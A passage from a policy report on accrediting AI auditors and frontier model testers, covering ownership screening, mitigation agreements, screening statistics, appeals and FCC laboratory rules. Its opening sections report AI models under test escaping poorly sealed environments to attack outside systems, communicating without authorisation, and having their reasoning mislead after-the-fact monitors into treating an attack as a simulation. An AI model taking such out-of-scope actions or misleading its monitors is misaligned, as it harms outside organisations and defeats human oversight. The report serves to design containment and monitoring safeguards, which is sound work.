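Fortune (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between the two companies, accepts that both could have checked the connection and watched the logs, and has handled the repairs as if they were its own responsibility. Irregular said the risks require closer cooperation across the industry, according to PBS. Irregular has also promised a white paper, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

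Anthropic's July account does not name the person or company that should have confirmed that the network was closed before the first run. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them, and wrote on 2 September that Anthropic's reply had not addressed the question. He is a critic of the company, but an accreditation authority would need the same answer. If no one had that job, the failure began with the contract rather than the faulty setting.

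An accrediting authority should ask applicants for separate evidence that they can protect model weights from theft and that they can contain a model under test. These are different skills, and Irregular's part in these incidents shows the risk of treating one as evidence of the other. Its chief executive helped to write the leading report on protecting model weights, which most authorities would have accepted as strong evidence of security expertise.

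### What Anthropic and AISI changed

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, along with some of its training, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. Before it resumed them, it asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow new practices, which it set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

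- Run each test in a sealed environment that connects only to the model's own interface, keep the access keys outside it, and check the seal before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the environment beforehand, without internet access and under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when it has none.
- State the permitted targets, actions and networks in the prompt as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
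- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop it if it goes out of bounds.

These practices address the failures in the table above, and accreditation authorities could adopt most of them unchanged. But they bind only Anthropic's partners. An assessor that works for four developers could face four sets of rules, and the model from the developer with the weakest rules would be covered only by those. An authority could set one minimum standard for all four.

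Some tests that need the internet may still go ahead if Anthropic and the evaluator can reliably stop a model that leaves its scope. Similarly, AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time, and it is adding finer controls on network traffic, live monitoring and checks that a task has a permitted solution. AISI admits that it once judged open access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Accredited assessors could easily make the same mistake, because people tend not to re-examine a test environment that was safe last year.

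Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents it investigated in depth. The new live monitors reliably did, but some monitors that review transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's stated reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. An assessor's monitor should therefore check the model's actions and where its traffic goes, and should not excuse an attack because of the model's explanation. Anthropic ran these tests on its own monitors, so an outsider should repeat them.

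Written limits help, but less than a sealed network. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, but Mythos 5 was harder to deter. Newer models behave better, but not well enough to make a barrier unnecessary. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside its limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time.

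### Conditions for accreditation

The table turns these lessons into conditions that an authority could attach to an approval. The time limits are judgement calls.

| Condition | Ordinary assessor | Frontier tester |
|---|---|---|
| Verified isolation | Only if it runs AI that can act on a network | A check before every evaluation by someone who did not build the environment; live monitoring that can end a run |
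| Written scope | Files and systems covered, and the date access ends | Same, plus permitted targets, actions and networks, and one named person for each safeguard |
| Incident notice | Client and authority within 72 hours | Developer and authority within 24 hours, near misses included; victims as soon as the tester identifies them |
| Deletion | Client files after a fixed period | Model material when the test ends; activity logs kept for at least two years |
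| Insurance | Negligence, and theft of client data | Same, plus harm that a model does to outsiders |

Isolation will not matter to Applicant A, because its auditors never run the hiring software. It may matter to a notified body. An authority could require it only for designation under the AI Act code that covers agentic AI and other emerging technologies, so an assessor of face-matching software could do without it.

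Whoever checks a frontier tester's environment should try to reach outside systems from inside it. Reading the configuration is not enough, because the problem in Irregular's exercises was a mistaken belief about it. The tester should record the result, and the developer should countersign it before the first run. If the test needs the internet, the tester should list the sites the model may reach and block the rest.

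Notice periods have to be short because victims may not know they need to act. Anthropic identified the first three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday. Three days is quick for a company still investigating, but someone with stolen passwords can use them over a weekend. The rule should also cover near misses, because warnings can appear long before the harm. According to Casar, OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team noticed unauthorised communication between its models in late May but that nobody escalated it. The Hugging Face attack followed in July.

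The assessor should notify the authority of an incident directly, and its contract with the developer should not be able to prevent this. The assessor should also name every other client that has used the same environment, because several developers may share one testing vendor, and a developer that knows only about its own incident cannot warn the others.

Erasing everything when the contract ends would protect secrets well, but it could also destroy evidence of incidents that nobody has noticed yet. Anthropic found the January incident only because it still had the transcripts in August. EUCC requires laboratories to keep evaluation records for years after a certificate ends. An authority could require assessors to delete weights, fine-tuned versions, activations and training data as soon as the test ends, but to keep encrypted logs of the model's actions and network traffic on a system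 that the testing team cannot alter. The developer could keep transcripts that describe dangerous capabilities, as long as the authority has a right to read them.

Nobody can prove that no other copy exists, so a signed statement of deletion, like a sworn certification about owners, mainly makes it easier to punish the signer if the statement turns out to be false. An assessor that worked by remote access has far less to delete, which is another reason to prefer that arrangement.

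The insurance rules for certifiers and notified bodies do not clearly cover a company that has no contract with the assessor and loses its database to a model under test. Applicant B's policy should cover such outsiders explicitly, and the authority should check that the policy does not exclude harm from AI.

Insurers are unlikely to cover a 40-person firm for the full value of a stolen frontier model. The developer chose to share the model and can better afford the loss, so it should bear most of that risk. It could also agree to compensate outsiders for harm beyond what the tester's insurance covers, unless the tester ignored the agreed safeguards. If the developer refuses and no insurer will cover the test, the authority should not let the tester run that model with its filters off.

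## Deciding an application on incomplete evidence

An authority can thoroughly check an applicant's owners, income, staff and computers and still not know whether the applicant is dangerous. People who take secret orders hide them, and an honest firm cannot prove that it will never receive any. The authority has to decide anyway, so it needs a rule about what it must show before it rejects an applicant.

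### Evidence of wrongdoing or unacceptable exposure

The authority could require evidence of wrongdoing, such as a stolen client file or a false declaration, before refusing an application. This protects honest applicants well, but a body that a foreign state secretly controls would pass until somebody caught it. Alternatively, the authority could act on exposure, meaning that somebody has the power to misuse the applicant and could do serious harm, even if nobody has done so yet.

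American defence rules take the exposure approach. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a contractor is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct it in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. Officials don't have to show that the foreign interest has ever used this power. They consider factors together, including the record of espionage against American targets, the contractor's own record of obeying the law and the sensitivity of the information it would see.

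The American government took a similar approach to Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove the company's products and gave six reasons. The law firm Venable (2018) points out that all six concerned links to Russia and none was direct evidence of wrongdoing or of a flaw in the software. Congress then passed its own ban, which Kaspersky challenged as an unconstitutional punishment. The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), describing the law as "prophylactic, not punitive" (quoted in SecurityWeek).

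That distinction is the best argument for a lower standard of proof. Refusing accreditation does not convict anyone, and the public should not have to wait for a theft before it is protected. But a small assessor that loses its whole market may suffer more than a large company that pays a fine, so an authority that refuses an applicant because of exposure owes that applicant a fuller explanation than a label.

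A case from Estonia suggests that an accreditor should also keep its restrictions proportionate and base them on real evidence of a threat. In 2022 the Estonian authorities limited how long the telecoms operator Elisa Eesti could use equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court* explains that they objected to the manufacturer, not to the technical features of each component. Tamara Ćapeta, an Advocate General who advises the CJEU, the EU's highest court, concluded in March 2026 that a state may restrict equipment on that basis if the measure is proportionate. According to Courthouse News' *Huawei ban faces EU law test as adviser weighs telecom security clash*, she also wants real evidence of a threat. Her opinion does not bind the court.

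Every assessor is exposed to its own government, so an authority that refused every applicant with any exposure would approve none. Before calling an applicant's exposure unacceptable, the authority should have to identify who could misuse the applicant, by what route and with what result. It should also have to explain why no measure short of refusal would block that route.

### Mozilla's refusal to trust DarkMatter

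Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had to choose between the two standards in public in 2019. It keeps a list of organisations it trusts to issue web security certificates, which let a browser confirm that it has reached, say, a bank's real website. An issuer that gave out a false certificate could help a spy pose as the bank and read what its customers type. Mozilla's position is much like that of an accreditation authority, because millions of people rely on the issuers it approves and cannot check them.

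DarkMatter, a security company with close links to the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), had applied to join the list. It could already issue certificates that Firefox accepted, because QuoVadis, an issuer on the list, had signed six intermediate certificates for it. Reuters then reported that DarkMatter had helped the UAE spy on dissidents and journalists.

Thayer (2019), in *DarkMatter Concerns*, opened the debate for Mozilla. He conceded that Mozilla had no direct evidence that DarkMatter had misused a certificate, but argued that reports from several sources made misuse likely. DarkMatter replied that its work was purely defensive and that it recorded all the web certificates it issued in public logs.

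Some participants objected that Mozilla was trying to predict the future. Others proposed grounds for rejection that needed less guesswork, such as dishonesty. One of them argued that if DarkMatter had lied to journalists about its business, nobody should trust its statements about websites either.

Kathleen Wilson, who ran Mozilla's certificate programme, wrote on its forum about an earlier mistake. When the Chinese organisation CNNIC applied in 2009, critics cited credible reports that it had taken part in surveillance. Wilson approved it because nobody had produced usable evidence that it broke Mozilla's policy. In 2015 Mozilla stopped trusting CNNIC after someone used an intermediate certificate under its authority to issue false certificates and intercept traffic. Wilson concluded that Mozilla should not ignore credible news reports again.

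The CNNIC case supports Wilson less than it seems to. The false certificates came from an Egyptian company to which CNNIC had carelessly given an intermediate certificate, not from the state spying the critics had predicted. Wilson also mentioned a counterexample, the Nordic telecoms company TeliaSonera, which had faced similar political objections and was still on the list. She knew of no evidence that it had knowingly issued a fraudulent certificate.

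In July, after more than four months of discussion, Thayer recommended refusal. He relied on four articles, which he considered independent of each other, and on the company's ownership. DarkMatter was moving its certificate business into a separate firm, DigitalTrust, but Faisal Al Bannai controlled both. Thayer doubted that the two could operate independently, whatever their legal structure.

Kathleen Wilson agreed and blocked the existing certificates as well. She compared Mozilla to the guarantor of a large loan, who should be very sure of the borrower because there is almost no remedy if the borrower defaults.

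DigitalTrust answered that it had met 508 audit controls and passed its audits three years in a row. It claimed that the press reports all repeated a single false allegation from 2016, and it accused Mozilla of bias against the UAE. It also demanded that Mozilla publish its new standard and apply it to every issuer with government work or a connection to hacking tools. The demand for equal treatment had some merit, because until early 2019 the investment firm Francisco Partners owned both Sectigo, a large issuer on Mozilla's list, and NSO Group, which sells phone spyware.

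Later evidence supported the journalists. In September 2021 three former American intelligence employees agreed to pay fines in a deal with the US Department of Justice. The Record's *US fines former NSA employees who provided hacker-for-hire services to UAE* reports that they had worked for DarkMatter as contractors between 2016 and 2019 and helped to build tools for breaking into iPhones. Their work makes DarkMatter's claim that it did only defensive work very hard to believe. It does not show that the certificate business would have issued a false certificate, so nobody knows whether the refusal prevented any harm.

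Mozilla reasonably refused DarkMatter on the basis of exposure, which it could not have done if it had required proof of misuse. Its procedure was weaker, because it decided how much suspicion was enough while the application was pending. An AI authority should publish its standard of evidence before it receives applications.

Refusal was also easier for Mozilla to justify than it would be for an authority that accredits frontier testers. Wilson repeated that Mozilla already had plenty of issuers and no good reason to take a risk on another. Thayer noted that Mozilla had removed the weighing of benefits against risks from its policy the year before. Frontier testers are scarce, so an AI authority should weigh what the public loses when it refuses one.

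### Four possible outcomes

Mozilla still left DarkMatter a way to offer certificates. Thayer and Wilson both said it could become a "managed" subordinate, meaning that an issuer already on the list would keep the secret keys and check who owned each website. DarkMatter could not then issue a false certificate by itself, so Mozilla would no longer need to know whether the company was honest.

An authority for AI assessors has a similar range of choices:

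- It can accept the applicant if the scheme's ordinary rules already block every serious route to harm.
- It can accept the applicant with conditions if the applicant can close a remaining route and the authority can check that it stays closed.
- It can narrow the scope if nobody can close the route but the applicant can do useful work without the access that makes it dangerous.
- It can refuse if neither conditions nor a narrower scope would work, or if the applicant lies or won't answer a relevant question.

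A narrower scope can still fail if the applicant can regain the same access elsewhere. Tor Project's *Distrust DarkMatter Intermediate CAs* discussion raised this doubt about Mozilla's decision, since a company can fairly easily obtain intermediate certificates under another name. Mozilla promised to treat any shell company as a breach. An AI authority should likewise apply its limits to the applicant's owners and sister companies.

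Automatic exclusions rule out any option between acceptance and refusal. Under the EU's proposed revision of its Cybersecurity Act, a supplier controlled by a designated country would lose access to public procurement, EU funding and standardisation work, according to Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence*. Member states have asked for more clarity about how the Commission would identify such suppliers. An authority that reviews frontier testers one by one can keep the intermediate options open.

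### American mitigation agreements

The United States has long accepted companies conditionally. Many of its defence contractors have foreign owners but can still handle classified information under a mitigation agreement. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes five kinds, which the table lists from lightest to strictest.

| Agreement | Foreign owner's position | What it closes off | What the owner keeps |
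|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to elect a director | Access to classified information, which the board certifies each year | Its shares and votes |
| Security control agreement | Entitled to a board seat, but not in control | Access to classified information, under the eye of an outside director and a security committee | Its seat and its say in the business |
| Special security agreement | In control | Access to classified information and a majority on the board | A minority of seats and a direct say in the business |
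| Proxy agreement | In control | Its votes, its board seats and routine visits | Legal title, the financial benefit and approval of a few major decisions |
| Voting trust | In control | The same, plus legal title to the shares | The financial benefit and approval of a few major decisions |

DCSA illustrates the use of a board resolution with a British investor who has 10% of the votes and no right to appoint a director. A Danish company with 25% and a board seat would need a security control agreement.

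Under a proxy agreement or a voting trust, three American citizens with security clearances vote the foreign owner's shares. They must live in the United States and have had no earlier involvement with the company or its owner. The owner can still block a sale of the company, a merger, a pledge of its shares, its closure or a bankruptcy filing, but cannot tell the company how to do its work.

A stricter agreement can give the contractor more access. A company under a special security agreement may need a separate national-interest finding before it sees top-secret material, but a company under a proxy agreement does not, because the owner no longer has a say in management.

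An AI authority could make the same trade by letting an assessor see more of a model as the assessor's owner gives up more power, but it should change the citizenship condition. An AI assessor's outside director needs to be approved by the authority and have no tie to the owner, and citizenship is a poor guide to whether someone qualifies.

The Code of Federal Regulations also lists measures to reduce foreign influence that does not come from owning shares, such as ending a foreign loan, reducing foreign income or moving the sensitive work into a separate unit. These would suit an assessor that depends on one government's grants.

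These agreements don't stop intruders or protect an employee whose home government threatens their family. They also need official supervision, because an agreement that no official ever checks would mainly reassure the authority. DCSA, for example, receives annual compliance reports, and special security and proxy agreements expire after five years.

The Pentagon proposed in May 2026 to extend these reviews to many unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million. Pillsbury, a law firm, estimates that the change would affect more than 37,000 entities, nearly 20 times as many as before. Covington expected a final rule later in the year (*Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements*, 2026). The extension would be a closer test for AI, since assessors hold commercial secrets that no government has classified. It would also show how well the reviewers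 cope with the extra work.

### The arithmetic of screening

Whatever outcomes are available, an authority will sometimes choose the wrong one. Suppose 200 assessors apply and 4 of them are compromised. The authority runs a check that catches 60% of compromised applicants and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, the results look like this:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4 |
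| Honest | 9.8 | 186.2 | 196 |
| Total | 12.2 | 187.8 | 200 |

The check flags about 12 applicants, of whom only about 2 are compromised. The rest are honest. The check wrongly flags just 5% of honest applicants, but there are many more of them than compromised ones. It also misses between 1 and 2 compromised applicants, who then receive official approval.

A flag is still useful evidence. Compromised applicants are flagged 12 times as often as honest ones (60% against 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds of compromise by 12. Here, 4 of the 200 applicants are compromised, so a flag raises the probability of compromise from 2% to about 20%. If only 1 of the 200 were compromised, a flag would raise it to about 6%, and if 1 in 10 were, to about 57%.

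Nobody knows what share of AI assessors are compromised. An official who treats a flag as near-proof of compromise is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that compromise is common.

A second check can reduce either kind of error but will usually increase the other. The table assumes that the second check is as accurate as the first and that their mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule | Honest applicants refused | Compromised applicants admitted |
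|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the single check flags | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| Refuse only if both checks flag | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Refuse if either check flags | 19.1 | 0.6 |

Two checks against the same company register will repeat the same errors, so the second should use a different source, such as bank records or interviews. The DarkMatter dispute was partly about whether sources were independent. Four articles with separate sources are much stronger evidence than four that repeat one allegation.

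How cautious an authority should be depends on what the assessor would see. Suppose that admitting a compromised assessor does three times as much harm as refusing an honest one. Refusal then does less harm on average only if the chance of compromise is above 1 in 4, so the authority should admit a flagged applicant with a 1 in 5 chance, perhaps with conditions. If admission would do 20 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 1 in 21, and the same applicant should not get the access it asked for. These multiples are illustrative, and an authority could not calculate them precisely. But narrowing the scope of access can change the decision without new evidence, because it reduces the harm a compromised assessor could do.

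The authority should use the first check to decide whom to investigate, and should not refuse an applicant because of a flag alone. It should also re-examine some cleared applicants, choosing those with the deepest access, because a random sample of 20 would include a compromised applicant only about one time in six.

On the same figures, if the authority refused all 12 flagged applicants and all of them appealed, an accurate appeal body would reverse about 10 refusals. An appeal body that upheld nearly all of them would probably be repeating the original check. Some honest firms will not appeal because they cannot afford a lawyer, so the authority should not treat a decision not to appeal as an admission.

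### Secret evidence, reasons and appeals

An applicant can correct a mistake only if it knows what the authority believes. Hungary's immigration system can deny people this knowledge. According to Matevžič's (2026) account of *Bukla (C-26/25)*, when the security agencies call a foreign citizen a threat, neither that person nor the immigration authority learns why. The agencies' opinion binds the authority, which therefore cannot judge whether expulsion is proportionate. Courts can read the secret file, but the person cannot answer allegations they have never seen.

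Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which brings such cases, but the CJEU has supported the central point since its *ZZ* ruling of 2013, which requires that the person learn the essence of the grounds for the decision even when state security justifies secrecy. *ZZ* concerned an EU citizen's right to enter a country, so it does not settle what a company applying for accreditation may demand.

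An opinion on companies comes closer. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Lithuania let its authorities exclude bidders from public contracts on security grounds, and excluded firms went to court. The Advocate General's opinion of September 2026 would allow a security body to issue a binding assessment that leads to automatic exclusion. Mondaq's *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Strict Safeguards For National Security Exclusions* lists the safeguards:

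- The assessment must be individual and up to date, and must show a real, present and sufficiently serious threat that matters for the particular contract.
- The exclusion must have its own time limit, with periodic review.
- The company must have a chance to present evidence and must receive reasons.
- A court must be able to examine the classified material independently.

Maculevičienė, in *The Balance Between National Security and EU Public Procurement Law*, warns of an "accountability gap" when one body makes the assessment, another applies it and neither answers the company. An accreditation authority that relies on a security service could easily create this gap. It should have to get the service's answer to each of the applicant's main objections and then make the decision in its own name.

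A short summary of secret evidence can often inform the applicant without exposing the source. "We believe that one of your directors receives money from a foreign government" does not reveal how the service found out, and the director can respond with bank records. When evidence cannot be summarised safely, Britain uses special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret file and argue for the excluded person. They usually cannot discuss the case with that person after seeing the file, so they may not learn of an innocent explanation.

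If the service will not allow disclosure of even a summary of its evidence, the authority should not refuse on that evidence alone. It can look for evidence it can disclose, or impose a limit it could justify for any similar applicant, such as a ban on holding model weights. This rule will occasionally admit someone the service was right to suspect, but the opposite rule would let an official end any assessor's business with an allegation that nobody can test.

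The authority should also tell the applicant its decision before telling anyone else. DigitalTrust says it learned of Mozilla's decision from Reuters. If the authority refuses an application, it should give its reasons, set a deadline for appeal and have the appeal heard by a body that took no part in the decision.

An authority that exceeds its powers may have to pay compensation. In June 2026 a Copenhagen court ordered the Danish state to pay the telecoms company TDC NET about $12 million because the removal of Huawei equipment from its network had gone beyond the rules (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). Advocate General Ćapeta's view is that a lawful removal order does not require compensation, according to Covington's *CJEU Advocate General Indicates That Communications Network Operators Can Lawfully Be Required* (2026). AI schemes with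 vague entry conditions are more exposed to this risk, because a court may find that they never gave the authority power to refuse an applicant over its ownership.

### Whether the authority is fit to decide

An authority that judges exposure needs staff who can read and question intelligence. Mozilla had only press reports and an open forum, but anyone could check its reasoning. A government office may have much more information but give less explanation for its decisions. In Romania, the Supreme Council of National Defence, whose approval was required by law, rejected Huawei's application to supply 5G equipment on 21 February 2024, and the government made the refusal official eight days later. Moise (2026), in *Procesul Huawei împotriva statului român a fost suspendat*, reports Huawei's complaint that the refusal was not based on an objective assessment or concrete findings. A Bucharest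 court has paused the case until the CJEU rules on Elisa Eesti.

The interests of an authority's staff and advisers can also distort its decisions. An official may own shares in a developer or hope to work for one, and the outside experts who advise on an application may work for the applicant's competitors. The authority should hold its staff and advisers to the same rules on shares, past jobs and declarations of interest that it applies to assessors. An expert from a rival firm could still explain a technical point but should not vote.

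Political pressure can favour either approval or refusal. A minister may want a national assessor approved before a trade fair, or a foreign one refused during a diplomatic quarrel. Public attention can also sway a decision. Wilson had rarely seen so much interest in an application as in DarkMatter's, and she took that as a reason for extra scrutiny. The attention brought useful information, but an equally risky company that no journalist had noticed would have faced less scrutiny.

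A simple safeguard is to have someone draft the decision without the applicant's name or country, using only the route, the possible harm and the country's relevant record. If the outcome changes when the names are added back, the authority should have to explain why. It should also log every contact with ministers about an application and let the appeal body read the log.

### The decision on Applicant A

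The accreditation body should accept Applicant A, but only to certify management systems. Its auditors read documents about hiring software, and no foreign owner or government appears to have a practical way to obtain anything valuable. The main danger is that it will pass a friendly client that should have failed. However, no single client dominates its income, and repeat checks on its files have a fair chance of catching serious leniency.

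The authority still does not know whether one of the freelancers is too close to a client. A mistake would be serious for the job seekers, but the authority could discover and correct it, so the uncertainty does not justify refusal. If a check flagged a freelancer, the firm could take that person off the client's audit while the authority investigated.

The approval should not cover inspection of clients' databases of job candidates. Applicant A should have to apply again for that work.

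### The decision on Applicant B

Applicant B, the frontier tester, should get a narrower approval with conditions. The state fund controls a holding company with 15% of the applicant's votes, and a stolen frontier model cannot be recalled. The authority should therefore act on the risk, even though nobody has shown that the applicant's staff or owners have done anything wrong.

The scope should cover tests of a model's answers and internals through the developer's own locked environment. It should exclude copies of the weights, which a 40-person firm probably could not protect. This limit would protect the weights better than any ownership agreement because it also guards against hackers and staff acting under threat. That benefit outweighs the drawbacks of remote access.

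A minority stake like this one would normally need one of the two lightest American agreements. Corporate Compliance Insights explains that the government usually settles for a board resolution or a security control agreement unless the investor has extra rights, such as a veto over board decisions. The right choice for Applicant B depends on its shareholders' agreement:

- If the holding company cannot appoint a director, a board resolution that shuts it out of client material and hiring for sensitive posts is enough, with a yearly certificate.
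- If it can appoint one, Applicant B should also have an independent director whom the authority approves and a security committee that excludes the holding company's director.
- If it has a veto over budgets or senior appointments, it should give up the veto before the approval starts.

A proxy agreement would be excessive, because the fund does not control Applicant B and three outside proxy holders would be a heavy burden for a firm of 40 people. Applicant B would face the same staff checks and rules on isolating models under test as any frontier tester. The approval should last two years, and Applicant B should report any new investment, loan or change in the fund's rights before it takes effect.

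The authority should refuse the application if Applicant B will not show it the shareholders' agreement, if the holding company insists on choosing the engineers who work with models, or if a declaration turns out to be false. Its written reasons should describe how the fund could gain access to the models and state plainly that the authority is not accusing anyone. Applicant B could then appeal on a point it can contest, for instance by showing that the holding company has no right to a board seat.

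## Recognising foreign assessors and subcontractors

An authority cannot examine every assessor itself. Some applicants already hold an approval from another country, and an approved assessor may subcontract work to a firm unknown to the authority. In both cases the authority relies on someone else's check, so it needs to know what that check covered.

### How an approval crosses a border

Suppose Applicant A, accredited at home to certify makers of hiring software, wins a client in Canada. Canadian customers can usually trust its certificate because accreditation bodies recognise each other's accreditations. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) set up the arrangement for testing and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) the one for certification. Both planned to hand over to a single successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated,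 at the start of 2026.

An accreditation body joins the mutual recognition arrangement after experts from its counterparts abroad visit it, watch it assess a laboratory or certifier, and check its work against ISO/IEC 17011. The experts return every few years. Members treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own, but only for the activities each has signed up for. A foreign authority should therefore confirm that the arrangement covers AI management systems before it relies on Applicant A's accreditation.

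These arrangements do not bind governments, which make their own mutual recognition agreements. For the products such an agreement covers, each country accepts assessments by bodies the other has designated, so an exporter needs only one assessment for both markets.

The EU AI Act allows for agreements of this kind. A notified body must normally have legal personality in a member state, but Article 39 makes an exception for bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU. They may do a notified body's work if they meet the conditions in Article 31 or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance". According to the Act's preamble, the Commission should seek such agreements, but none appears to cover the AI Act yet. A Canadian firm that wanted to become a notified body would therefore need an EU subsidiary.

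Article 31's gaps on cybersecurity and ownership also carry over to Article 39. EU negotiators could fill those gaps in the agreement, for instance by requiring each side to share what it knows about an assessor's owners.

### Why recognition proves competence only

The visiting experts check whether an accreditation body can tell a good laboratory from a bad one. They do not trace the laboratory's shareholders or try to break into its servers. Until 2025 the FCC similarly assessed test laboratories' technical ability but ignored who owned them, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC bans 'bad labs' from certifying devices* (2025).

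Technical competence does not prove that a laboratory is secure, because a laboratory that copied a phone's design for its government could still measure the phone's signal correctly. Some laboratories still treat competence as proof of security. After the FCC withdrew recognition from several state-owned laboratories, the Chongqing Academy of Information and Communications Technology replied in a letter that it "firmly believes" a state-owned laboratory that meets international standards is no threat to the United States (Broadband Breakfast, *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification*, 2025).

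Agreements between governments have the same limit. In an order of 30 April 2026, the FCC claimed that reciprocal agreements "ensure a maximum level of integrity", but in a notice adopted the same day it asked the public whether such agreements "meaningfully reduce the risk of IP theft". The FCC was right to question this, because a country can open its market to American laboratories and still spy on American companies.

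Hong Kong has a reciprocal agreement with the United States, so the FCC treats its laboratories as well placed to test American devices. Yet the ownership rule that the FCC (2025) adopted a year earlier counts Hong Kong as part of a foreign adversary. A privately owned laboratory there can satisfy both the agreement and the ownership rule, even though the local authorities could compel its staff to hand over a client's files.

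### What the FCC adopted in 2026

Some trade reports of the April decision confused what the FCC had adopted with what it had only proposed. *FCC Adopts Rules Prohibiting the Use of Testing Labs in Non-MRA Countries*, in the magazine *In Compliance*, described a ban on laboratories in countries without a reciprocal agreement. The final rule contained no such ban, and the FCC did not adopt one until 29 October. The magazine also reported that laboratories must name their foreign employees, but the rule requires only the number and location of all employees and agents who do the recognised work.

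| Measure | 30 April 2026 | 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster review for laboratories in the US or reciprocal economies | Adopted | Still in place |
| Disclosure of staff numbers and locations | Adopted | Still in place |
| End of recognition for laboratories elsewhere | Proposed | Adopted, from 1 December 2028 |
| $20,000 fee for testing elsewhere | Proposed | Absent from law firms' summaries of the order |
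| Exclusion of bodies that a non-reciprocal economy owns or controls | Raised as a question | Still under consultation |

A "reciprocal economy" is one that has a mutual recognition agreement with the United States or a trade agreement with similar terms. The faster review applies only to new kinds of technology, for which certification bodies need the FCC's guidance before they can approve a device. In 2024 American laboratories tested 3.6% of newly approved devices, and laboratories in countries with mutual recognition agreements tested 12.5%. The FCC expected the faster review to save these laboratories' customers about $770,000 a year. It called that estimate conservative because the estimate leaves out the value of selling a product sooner, but the incentive still looks too small to move much testing out of China.

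The FCC asks where staff work because a government can put pressure on anyone in its territory. Laboratories give a business address for each place of work, and the FCC does not collect home addresses unless it is investigating a false answer. An AI authority could ask for the same information with little extra work.

The October order goes much further. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing* (2026), lists Japan, the United Kingdom, Vietnam and the EU countries among the reciprocal economies and names mainland China as the largest economy outside the group. When the ban was still a proposal, CAICT, a Chinese state telecoms academy, expected it to affect India, Thailand and the Philippines too. Devices that are already approved keep their approval. The policy partly restores an old one, since the FCC says that until 2015 it accepted tests only from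 the United States and countries with mutual recognition agreements.

The FCC's main argument in October was about the concentration of testing in China. Laboratories there did 82.3% of the previous year's testing, according to Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026). The FCC has no direct authority in China and no agreement under which another government would help it. Its worry about dependence is sensible even if every Chinese laboratory is honest.

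Being in the same country does not justify treating all laboratories alike. Legal 500's *FCC To Vote On Limiting Equipment Authorization Testing* (2026) reports that the FCC's draft order rejected waivers for individual laboratories and lighter rules for low-risk products, and Steptoe reports that the final order mostly follows the draft. Under these rules, a German-owned laboratory in Shanghai with a perfect record would lose its recognition, even for testing baby monitors.

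### Subcontractors and cloud hosts

Suppose the notified body for the stadium's face-matching software hires a Canadian laboratory to measure error rates and rents servers from an American cloud company. Article 33 of the AI Act clearly covers the laboratory. The notified body must:

- ensure that the laboratory meets the conditions in Article 31;
- inform the notifying authority;
- obtain the software company's agreement;
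- take full responsibility for the laboratory's work;
- keep records of the laboratory's qualifications and work for five years after the subcontract ends.

The authority has a right to be told of the choice but no explicit right to approve it beforehand. The notified body also makes the first decision on whether the laboratory's cybersecurity is "suitable", even though it wants the laboratory's help. Notified bodies must publish a list of their subsidiaries but need not list their subcontractors, so people in the training images could not find out that a Canadian firm had seen their faces.

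It is unclear whether a notified body may subcontract to a Canadian firm. If every condition in Article 31 applies to subcontractors, including legal personality in a member state, only EU firms qualify. A notified body could argue that the condition on legal personality applies only to notified bodies. Authorities should settle this in guidance before notified bodies sign such contracts.

Article 33 may not cover the cloud company. The article concerns "specific tasks connected with the conformity assessment", and a notified body could argue that providing servers is not such a task. Yet the servers might hold the whole set of training images. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, courts can order an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data are stored in Frankfurt. The notified body can encrypt stored files with a key that only it holds, but ordinary servers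 must decrypt the images to run a test on them.

An authority should therefore ask for a list of every outside company that stores client material or could read it, including the cloud company's support contractors. Applicant A could produce this list in an afternoon. EU banks already keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers under DORA, the law that also governs their security tests.

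A rule on where an AI assessor's staff may work should start with computer support workers, whose work the FCC's October order exempts. The order bars a recognised laboratory from running tests, analysing results or approving reports from a non-reciprocal economy, and Mondaq's *FCC Proposes New Geographic Limits On Equipment Testing* explains that this also covers an employee who works there remotely. The order groups computer support with payroll and scheduling, but at an AI assessor, a support worker who can reset passwords may be able to open every client's files, while an engineer drafting a report may see only one model's answers.

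Frontier testers need tighter limits on subcontracting than ordinary assessors do. The FCC bars certification bodies from outsourcing their reviews and decisions, and an AI authority could likewise forbid Applicant B to subcontract any work that involves a model's internals. For other work, such as building a test environment, both the developer and the authority should approve the subcontractor before work begins.

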